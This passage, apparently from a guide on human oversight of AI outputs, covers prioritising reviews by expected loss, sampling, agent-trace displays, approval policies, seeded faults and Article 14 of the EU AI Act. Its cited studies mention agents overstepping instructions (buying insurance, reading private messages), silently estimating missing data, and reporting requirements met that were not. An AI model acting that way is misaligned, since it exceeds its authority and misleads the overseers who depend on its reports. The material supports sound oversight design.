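3. Multiply the error rate, detection rate and loss to get the average loss that one check prevents. Drop any class where this is less than the check costs.
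4. Divide the loss prevented by the time the check takes, and give the available time to the class with the highest result, then the next highest, until the time runs out.
5. Keep back a few minutes for a random sample of the outputs that nobody would otherwise check.

Suppose a system produces 200 outputs a day, the reviewers have 120 minutes, and a check catches 80 percent of errors and raises no false alarms. All losses are in minutes of extra work.

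| Class | Outputs a day | Share wrong | Loss from a missed error | Minutes per check | Loss prevented per check | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 150 | 0.5% | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Medium risk | 40 | 3% | 500 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| High risk | 10 | 10% | 5,000 | 6 | 400 | 67 |

Checking a low-risk output takes a minute and saves 24 seconds, so the reviewers skip those outputs. Checking all ten high-risk outputs takes an hour and prevents an expected 4,000 minutes of loss. In the other hour, they can check 20 medium-risk outputs, which prevents another 240 minutes, for a total of 4,240. If they checked outputs at random instead, they would get through about 73 and prevent about 1,650 minutes of loss.

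Checking everything would take 330 minutes and prevent 4,540 minutes of loss. The selective plan achieves 93 percent of the benefit in 36 percent of the time. A third hour of reviewing would cover the remaining medium-risk outputs and prevent another 240 minutes of loss, so the organisation should pay for it if it can.

Rechecking the high-risk outputs might be an even better use of time. The reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in that class, and these missed errors lose 1,000 minutes a day on average, more than all the other remaining errors together. A second person would need about 55 minutes to recheck the high-risk outputs that passed. This would prevent more loss than spending the same time on medium-risk outputs, as long as the second person caught at least 22 percent of the errors the first had missed.

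Many systems send an output to a person when the machine's confidence falls below a fixed level. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows why a single level is rarely best when some errors have worse consequences than others. With the figures above, a 1 percent chance of error justifies checking a medium-risk or high-risk output, but a low-risk output is worth checking only if the chance is above 1.25 percent. The paper's rule also uses the error rate after review. If reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove, review isn't worth having even if it is free.

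Whether a reviewer can fix an error may matter too. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank outputs by the chance of an error, multiplied by its severity and how easily someone could correct it, then divided by the effort needed to review it. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Both this ranking and one based on risk alone selected almost only wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct 102 of the errors selected by the fuller ranking and only about 43 of those selected by risk alone. No people took part, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as correctable.

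The fuller rule also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they tended to be hard to correct. A reviewer who can block a wrong answer prevents the loss without correcting it. Designers should therefore rank by ease of correction only where reviewers have to correct the errors they find.

Working down the list in order can leave a little time unused at the end, when the next check doesn't fit into the minutes left. Park and colleagues point out that finding the best selection is a harder calculation, known as a knapsack problem. It is seldom worth doing, because working in order falls short of the best selection by less than the value of one check.

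### Sampling the outputs that nobody checks

Under the plan, reviewers skip 150 low-risk outputs a day because someone estimated that only 0.5 percent of them are wrong. If nobody checks any of these outputs, nobody will find out whether the estimate is right. A software update could raise the error rate to 5 percent, making a low-risk check as valuable per minute as a medium-risk one, without the reviewers noticing.

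Checking five randomly chosen low-risk outputs a day would take reviewers 5 minutes and prevent 2 minutes of loss. Spending those 5 minutes on medium-risk outputs would prevent 20 minutes of loss, so checking the random sample instead would add about 18 minutes of loss a day. In return, if the error rate among low-risk outputs rose to 5 percent, the reviewers would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one error within ten working days.

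Confirming that the class is still safe to ignore takes longer. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1.25 percent, the reviewers need about 300 checks with no errors, which takes 60 days of sampling. If they find one error, they need about 475 checks in total. They could do 300 checks in two days by checking the whole class, but they would learn only about those two days.

Reviewers shouldn't choose the sample, because they might pick outputs that look odd or are quick to check. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises including extra cases of the kinds an automatic filter is most likely to misjudge, then adjusting the results to match the actual proportions. If these cases make up a tenth of the outputs but half of the sample, each error found among them should count for less in the overall estimate.

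Organisations can also use the results of earlier checks to decide where to check next. Ye and Lyu (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a limited number of human checks among tasks when nobody knows in advance how unreliable the machine is at each. Their method gives more checks to tasks where the results so far leave the most uncertainty. It matched the accuracy of equal sharing with up to 22.7 percent fewer human checks in one comparison and up to 4.5 percent fewer in another. But the method aims to estimate quantities accurately, not to catch the most harmful errors, so an organisation with both aims still has to decide how much time to give each.

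A sample also can't reveal errors that reviewers can't detect. A reviewer who misses every error will report the class as clean, so the organisation needs a separate estimate of the detection rate, for instance from seeded faults.

### Experiments on the cost of checking

The procedure so far treats the effort a check takes as fixed, but designers can reduce it, and people then check more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Earlier studies had found that people accepted an AI system's wrong answers just as often when it explained them as when it didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanation had often been as much work as doing the task.

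Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, where finding the way unaided was hard, it reduced overreliance. The same route written out as a list of directions did not help, presumably because following "left, up, right" through a large maze is tedious. When the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions.

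People also responded to the benefit of checking. In an experiment with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. This fits the view that people weigh the effort of a check against what they gain from it, and it is hard to explain if they trust machines out of habit.

Mazes are unusually well suited to this kind of help. A wrong answer always came with a route that anyone could see was impossible, whereas a real system's explanation can be fluent and consistent but wrong. The participants also met an error in one in five mazes, so they had more reason to check than the user of a system that fails one time in a thousand.

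Even when checks are quick and available, people may not choose one that could expose an error. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but many still relied too much on the chatbot, and some used it to check its own answers. People also agreed with its wrong answers more often when it had a warm manner.

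### Ways to make a check cheaper

The simplest way to make a check easier is to put the evidence beside the claim it supports. If an AI system reads an invoice and reports a total of €4,310, the screen can show the relevant part of the invoice next to the figure, so the reviewer doesn't have to open the document and search for it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete.

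A display of evidence doesn't draw attention to what is missing. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for food scientists that displayed a table of the facts it had retrieved from a database. When asked why spinach is good for gout, the chatbot looked up gout but failed to recognise spinach as a food to look up. The only sign of this in the table was a missing row. Lee and colleagues built a better display and tried it with six researchers, but the researchers still couldn't check information that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

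Designers can also show only the necessary readings at first. The Berlin students had to learn which two or three readings settled each diagnosis, but a designer who knows them can put those readings at the top of the screen and leave the rest one click away. For AI agents, the useful reading is often the effect of an action, and many permission requests don't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and uninformative requests played a part in 31 of these. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. A list of the files the script would change or delete would be quicker to judge.

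Another way to narrow the search is to give the reviewer a particular error to confirm or reject. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) starts from the idea that checking a specific suspected error can be easier than finding one. In the paper's system for scientific problems, one stage looks for errors in a proposed solution, and another discards trivial or imaginary ones. But a reviewer who receives three suspected errors may not look for others.

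A quick independent test may take the least effort to check. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that changes how a program retries a failed request. The agent can explain in prose why the new version won't overload the server, but a test that simulates a series of failures will show whether the retries stop. The person can run it in seconds without having to trust the explanation. The agent shouldn't write the test itself, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a similar doubt about having one AI model approve another's work.

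A faster check can increase total losses if it misses more errors. In the example of 200 outputs, suppose a new display halves the time for a high-risk check to 3 minutes. That frees half an hour for checking medium-risk outputs, which prevents another 120 minutes of loss. But if the detection rate for high-risk errors falls from 80 percent to below 77.6 percent, the additional missed errors cause more than 120 minutes of loss. Designers therefore need to measure both the time and the detection rate whenever they simplify a display.

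### Three studies of agent traces

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Their agent used a web browser to carry out errands and answer questions, and kept a trace of its steps with text and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, people used the ordinary trace, which many found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

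The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Seconds spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 |
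| Written summary with links | 52% | 83% | 294 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this, because a plan can look sensible even when the agent carries it out wrongly. A specification directs attention to the answer instead. But the evidence for ranking the designs is thin, because each percentage for wrong answers comes from 23 judgements and each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

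In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the ordinary trace.

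The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. When they missed an error, their confidence that the answer was right rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

Cutting review time by 15 percent without missing more errors would still be useful, since reviewers could check more outputs. The extra confidence is a concern, because someone who feels sure is unlikely to look again or ask a colleague. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a tick.

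The study had only 12 participants, so the time saving could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is barely statistically significant. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit that would appear in hurried daily use.

### Making people think before they accept

Some designs deliberately add effort, for example by requiring a person to decide before seeing the AI system's answer, wait for the answer to appear, or give a reason before approving it. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people, in which such designs reduced overreliance but explanations did not. The participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the designs also made people follow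 correct advice less often, so some of the benefit came with more false alarms.

The method doesn't always work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The kind of thinking a design prompts may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

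The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest wrong plans, and the group that considered changes accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that looking for assumptions is better than asking nothing. But people rated the question about changes as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably pick the worse one.

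These experiments show how people react to an unfamiliar demand, but a reviewer may face the same demand thousands of times. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may likewise learn to enter meaningless text when a form requires a reason. Jarmak suggests asking for details that the reviewer can find only by looking, such as which access rule changed and which test shows that it still keeps outsiders out. Even then, a supervisor should read some of the answers to check whether they have become formulaic.

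Forced thought takes time, so the designer should save it for the outputs where errors do the most harm. If writing a reason takes one minute, requiring it for all 200 outputs would take 200 minutes, more than the reviewers have. Requiring it for only the ten high-risk outputs would take 10 minutes. Spent on the medium-risk class instead, those 10 minutes would have prevented 40 minutes of loss. To make up for that, the requirement only has to raise the detection rate for high-risk errors from 80 to 80.8 percent.

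### Approving everything or only some things

An organisation may prefer a simpler rule, that a person must approve every output, but this is safer than checking a selection only if people have enough time. With 120 minutes for 200 outputs, reviewers can spend 36 seconds on each, while a proper check of a high-risk output takes six minutes. If a rushed check catches errors in proportion to the time spent on it, reviewers will prevent only about 530 minutes of loss a day, compared with 4,240 under the selective plan.

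Even without a backlog, people approve things they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the instructions. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

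| Who decided | Requests per person | Total time | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| An AI model first, then the person | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The person's own rules | 11 | 129 seconds | 40% |

People who saw every action still approved 40 percent of those that exceeded the agent's instructions. They may have welcomed some of these actions. Nearly nine in ten people allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the share approved to 32 percent. Tiredness from too many requests can't fully explain the approvals, because the second group saw only ten requests and approved slightly more of the unauthorised ones.

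The rules did little because people usually didn't use them to settle decisions in advance, which is the only way a rule saves attention. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions that the agent asked about.

The number of requests may matter more over a longer session. After 50 or more requests, Anthropic's testers were less than a third as likely to catch a dangerous command as they were early in a session. If the extra requests caused that decline, a filter that kept the number small would need to pass on only about 30 percent of dangerous commands for people to catch as many as they would by reviewing everything. If the filter passed on a much smaller share, it would be better to have people review every request.

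*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the volume of code was growing faster than people could review it, mostly because of AI agents. Meta's RADAR system scores each change for risk, has an AI model read it, runs automatic tests, and puts qualifying changes into use without human review. For an AI-written change to qualify, AI-written changes of the same type must also have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. RADAR had put more than 331,000 changes into use, and the changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes.

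RADAR takes the safest changes, so this doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. At that setting, even before any review, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones. Meta could measure how much human review adds by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to people as well.

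The case for universal approval is strongest when the organisation can't tell which outputs are dangerous. Suppose three of the ten high-risk outputs in the earlier example look low-risk. The selective plan then prevents about 3,110 minutes of loss, still much more than random checking. Giving the reviewers the full 330 minutes to check everything would prevent about 1,430 more, for an extra 210 minutes of work. With correct labels, the same extra time would prevent only 300 more. An organisation with a new system and no error records should therefore check everything properly at first, if it has the time, and relax the checks one class at a time as evidence accumulates. Jarmak points out that hundreds of successful restarts of a program don't show whether an agent can safely change passwords.

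Irreversible harm is a separate reason to ask for approval every time. Suppose a command could delete a company's only copy of its records, and recreating them would take 100,000 minutes of work. Even if a person spends 10 seconds on each request and catches only 5 percent of wrong commands, asking is worthwhile if more than one such command in 30,000 is wrong. No amount of work can undo some harms, such as a leak of medical records.

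An organisation can combine the two policies by requiring approval for certain kinds of action, regardless of their estimated risk. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders. They must ask before submitting any computation and before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because writing there could let them change their own permissions. This fixed rule doesn't require estimating how likely the agent is to be wrong, and it produces few enough requests for people to read them.

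The approval step also has to be able to stop the action. Jarmak built a queue to hold an agent's decisions for human approval, but later found that some scripts continued without approval when a component was missing.

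## Measuring and training the people who check

An approval step can stop a wrong action only if the approver notices that it is wrong. An organisation can measure how often approvers notice, but to judge the result it also needs to know how often a careful person could have noticed in the time available.

### When a missed failure is nobody's fault

Suppose an operator watches 12 gauges in turn and reads one every 5 seconds, which means reading each gauge once a minute. A pump fails, and its gauge shows the failure for 40 seconds before the plant shuts itself down. Even an operator who never pauses or misreads a gauge will catch only about 67 percent of these failures. With 30 gauges, the same operator will catch about 27 percent.

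Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of argument in 2000 to criticise research on complacency. Researchers had often taken a missed failure as a sign that the operator was complacent. Moray and Inagaki replied that even an ideal monitor, who divides limited time in the best possible way, must miss some failures, and that only someone who looks less often than the ideal monitor is complacent. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a poorly designed system.

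In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey instead explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention when they work with a machine. They found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

The two accounts require different measurements. Under Moray and Inagaki's standard, a researcher compares how often someone looks with the best possible rate. By that standard, the Berlin students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis were not at fault. Parasuraman and Manzey would say that the students' attention failed. An organisation therefore has to find out both whether people look often enough and whether they take in what they see.

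### How often to look

The best interval between looks depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a delay does and how much a look costs. Suppose there are r failures an hour, each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs h, each look costs c, and the operator looks every T hours. Looking then costs c/T per hour. On average a failure begins halfway between two looks, so it lasts T/2 hours before the operator sees it, and delays cost r·h·T/2 per hour. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which happens when

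T = √(2c / (r·h)).

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter on the mathematics of maintenance, derives this as a good approximation when the operator looks many times for each failure.

If a look takes 2 minutes, a failure occurs once in 100 hours and each hour of delay causes 100 minutes of extra work, the operator should look every 2 hours. Looking and the extra work then take an average of 2 minutes per hour in total. Looking twice or half as often raises this to 2.5 minutes. A rough estimate of the failure rate is therefore good enough, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

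An operator should check less often as a system becomes more reliable, but not in proportion. If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes only 10 times longer, rising from 2 hours to 20. An operator who checks 100 times less often, once every 200 hours, incurs five times the lowest possible cost.

The formula assumes that every look reveals a failure if there is one. If each look has only a 50% chance of revealing a failure, the average failure lasts one and a half intervals before the operator notices it, and the best interval between looks falls from 2 hours to about 70 minutes. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. If a part becomes more likely to fail as it wears out, the intervals should get shorter. In one of the chapter's examples, the first interval is more than four times as long as the fourteenth.

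Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, starts from a rule that Thomas Sheridan proposed in *how often supervisor should sample*. A reading becomes less useful as it ages, so the operator has to weigh that loss against the drawbacks of looking again. Moray suggests that, for an operator with many displays, these drawbacks can include the chance of missing something on another display in the meantime. The best interval between checks of one gauge therefore depends on what is happening on the other displays.

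People can come close to the best pattern. Moray describes an experiment by Senders and colleagues in which people watched four voltmeters whose needles moved at different speeds. Beginners might check the meters in order. After several hours of practice, people looked at each meter about as often as was mathematically optimal, although they had become less aware of their eye movements.

But the needles in that experiment were always moving. Moray warned that people may come to treat a very rare event as impossible and stop looking for it, because they never find anything. He proposed a computer that records which displays an operator has called up and reminds them of any left unread for too long. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment on predicting a fluctuating signal in which people made the opposite error, avoiding long intervals even when these were best.

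*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies Moray and Inagaki's standard to a flight simulation in which a machine handled one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each pattern of monitoring, so a researcher can compare what people did with the pattern that has the lowest penalty. When the researchers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

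In that model, the best pattern didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. This can't be true of every system, because reliability affects the best interval in the formula above. A designer should therefore work out the standard for their own system before calling anyone complacent.

### Records that mislead

Most software can report how many outputs a person approved, what share they rejected and how long each one was on the screen. Suppose two reviewers see the same 100 outputs, five of which are wrong. One rejects the five wrong outputs, and the other rejects five sound ones. Both have a rejection rate of 5 percent, although the second approved every error. A manager who responds to a low rejection rate by setting a target for it may only encourage people to reject sound work.

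Time on screen can mislead too, because a reviewer can leave an output open for 6 minutes while doing something else. Very short times are more informative, since someone who approves an output after 2 seconds has not done a check that takes 6 minutes. Logs have a similar problem. Bainbridge notes that having operators write one is a classic way of making them pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

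The most direct measure is the share of errors people catch and the share of correct outputs they reject. Without the second figure, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Another useful measure is the share of necessary checks that people make, if the designer has listed those checks for each kind of output and the software records which ones are made. Someone who skipped a necessary check can't have settled the question. A complete record is weaker evidence that they did settle it, as the Berlin students showed.

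An organisation can check whether reviewers take in the evidence they open by comparing how long they spend on evidence that supports the machine's answer with how long they spend on evidence that contradicts it. The Berlin students who rejected the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the readings conflicted with it. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each kind of evidence may not be noticing the contradictions. The comparison works better over many cases than for one, because a person who spots a contradiction at once may also be quick. It also requires some outputs the organisation knows to be wrong.

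### Placing known faults among real work

An organisation can provide such outputs by seeding faults, which means placing known errors among real cases. Airports have long done this with software called threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added that item.

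In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9 percent of bags. Its two libraries each held about 1,000 threat pictures, which showed every item from four angles. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year.

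An organisation that wants to test reviewers of automated outputs in the same way has to do four things:

1. **Choose realistic faults.** The best source is the system's own past errors, in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of obvious errors and 40 percent of subtle ones. If four fifths of the seeded faults are obvious, the reviewers will score 84 percent. If four fifths of the real errors are subtle, they will catch only 51 percent of those. A library of past errors also leaves out the ones that nobody ever found, so the score will probably be too high.
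2. **Hide them.** Reviewers can know that the organisation seeds faults, as the screeners did, but they shouldn't be able to tell which outputs contain them. Seeded faults should arrive at random times, in the usual format and through the usual channel.
3. **Make them harmless.** A projected gun can't hurt anyone, but a seeded payment error could send real money. The software should mark each seeded output where reviewers can't see the mark, and block that output even if they approve it. The organisation should test the block before it starts. It also has to return the genuine output for review, just as a screener who finds a projected threat must inspect the bag again without it.
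4. **Calculate the detection rate.** This is the number of seeded faults that people caught divided by the number they saw, and the organisation should calculate it separately for each kind of fault.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch 80 percent of seeded faults and have found 40 real errors, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which about 10 got past them. The estimate holds only if the seeded faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

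Even at airports, realistic test images are hard to produce. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images to which software had added a threat. The screeners judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

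### How many seeded faults are enough

A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 seeded faults has a detection rate of 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 94 percent, so the reviewer might miss half of all errors or hardly any. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent.

Comparing people fairly also requires testing each person on many faults, because some people will get easier ones than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's results that comes from real differences between them. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners missed at least a tenth of the images on average. If nearly everyone catches nearly everything, good and poor screeners get similar scores.

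A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone's job. They found that a standard formula predicted how reliability grows with the number of images:

new reliability = k·R / (1 + (k − 1)·R),

where R is the current reliability and k is how many times more images there are. Starting from 0.7 with 100 images, a screener needs about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. At one seeded fault in every 34 bags, 390 images means more than 13,000 bags.

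Screeners who did better on projected images were also more likely to find real forbidden items. The airport measured this in almost 1,200 tests, in which it sent people through security with such items in their luggage. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues describe a 2017 study that found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

Few organisations have as many cases as an airport. A reviewer who gets one seeded fault each working day needs about five months to see 100. Ten reviewers would together see 100 in two weeks, which is enough to judge how the team is doing but not to rank its members.

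Seeding also takes time from real checks. In the earlier example with 120 minutes of review a day, one seeded high-risk output takes 6 minutes, in which reviewers could have checked two medium-risk outputs and prevented 24 minutes of loss. But if their detection rate for high-risk errors had slipped unnoticed from 80 to 60 percent, the organisation would be losing another 1,000 minutes a day. Seeded faults could reveal this drop, which the random sample of low-risk outputs can't show because it measures how often the machine is wrong.

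### Rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a laboratory version of baggage screening in which people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1 percent of images as when they appeared in 50 percent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they catch fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms, and they decide sooner that nothing is there. They also look at fewer objects in each image. Asking people to report anything doubtful might correct their reluctance to report, though with more false alarms, but it won't help them see an object they never looked at.

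Seeding faults makes errors more frequent, so it may keep reviewers more alert as well as measure how many errors they catch. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and the organisation adds faults to another 30, reviewers see about 31 errors per 1,000 outputs. Their detection rate applies to real errors only while the seeding continues. An organisation that seeds faults for one week every three months will measure only how alert people are in that week.

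*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that seeding, or inserting known cases, did not improve detection beyond what two people achieved by screening the same images. When the aim is to catch more errors, adding a second reviewer may be a better use of time than seeding.

Designers often propose to keep operators alert by giving them more to detect. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Airports reduce the loss of trust by telling screeners immediately when a threat they found was artificial. Reviewers of automated outputs need the same feedback, including for the faults they missed, or they will blame the machine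 for errors that the organisation planted.

### Training people to find faults

A low detection rate doesn't show whether someone needs training, more time or a better display. If people catch the same seeded faults when they have no deadline, more training is unlikely to solve the problem.

Strategic guidance alone did not help the novice naval technicians in *Training of systematic diagnosis*. Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000) later had more success with a course called structured troubleshooting. It taught technicians a general method and a breakdown of their own equipment into functions and sub-functions, so they could apply each step to a particular part. Technicians who took this course solved twice as many faults as those with traditional training, and in less time. The course was also shorter than the traditional one.

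The course may have succeeded because it taught the equipment along with the method. The equivalent for people who review an AI agent's code would be to teach them a review method on the programs they maintain, using errors the agent has made in those programs. Such training can also let people experience the machine being wrong firsthand, which made the Berlin students more careful.

### Keeping the skill to take over

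A reviewer who rejects a machine's answer may then have to find the right one, and Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice this requires. An experienced operator who has only watched an automatic process for years may no longer be skilled at controlling it by hand. On taking over, they may overcorrect, wait to see the effect of each action, and be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own mistakes. They have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

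Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve facts easily only if they use them often. Bainbridge compared an operator's unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Classroom teaching without practice won't replace that knowledge. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned their skills by running the process manually, which later operators would have no chance to do.

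Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who suddenly takes over from a machine hasn't had that time, so the design should provide a safe way to hold or stop the process while they catch up. A user who hasn't followed an agent's work for the last hour is in much the same position.

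Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If this is impractical, they can practise on a simulator. A crude simulator is enough for learning how the process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

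For diagnosis, an organisation could hide the machine's answer in a small random share of cases until the reviewer has given their own. This would give reviewers practice and measure how well they diagnose unaided. If their unaided accuracy falls year after year, the organisation will know before it needs them to take over. The Berlin students kept their skill at diagnosis when they lost the aid, but they had used it for only a few hours.

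Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. Training for these systems is also the easiest to cut, because nothing seems to be going wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,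 training and authority.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Because the timetable has been changing, the current consolidated text of the Act is the best source for the date that applies to an organisation.

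Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so no score on seeded faults can prove compliance. But if a provider or user has to show that oversight is effective, a measured detection rate, its confidence interval and a record of the necessary checks are stronger evidence than a count of approvals. A certificate from a course on automation bias is also weaker evidence, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

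A reviewer may catch every seeded fault and still not know how to stop the system, or lack the authority to do it. The organisation can test this separately with a drill in which someone has to halt the system, and record how long it takes and whether everything stops.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person independently catches 80 percent of false matches, together they will catch 96 percent. If the second person sees the first one's decision and usually agrees, the figure could be barely above 80 percent. Sending both people the same seeded false matches, without showing either the other's answer, would measure how often they miss the same ones.
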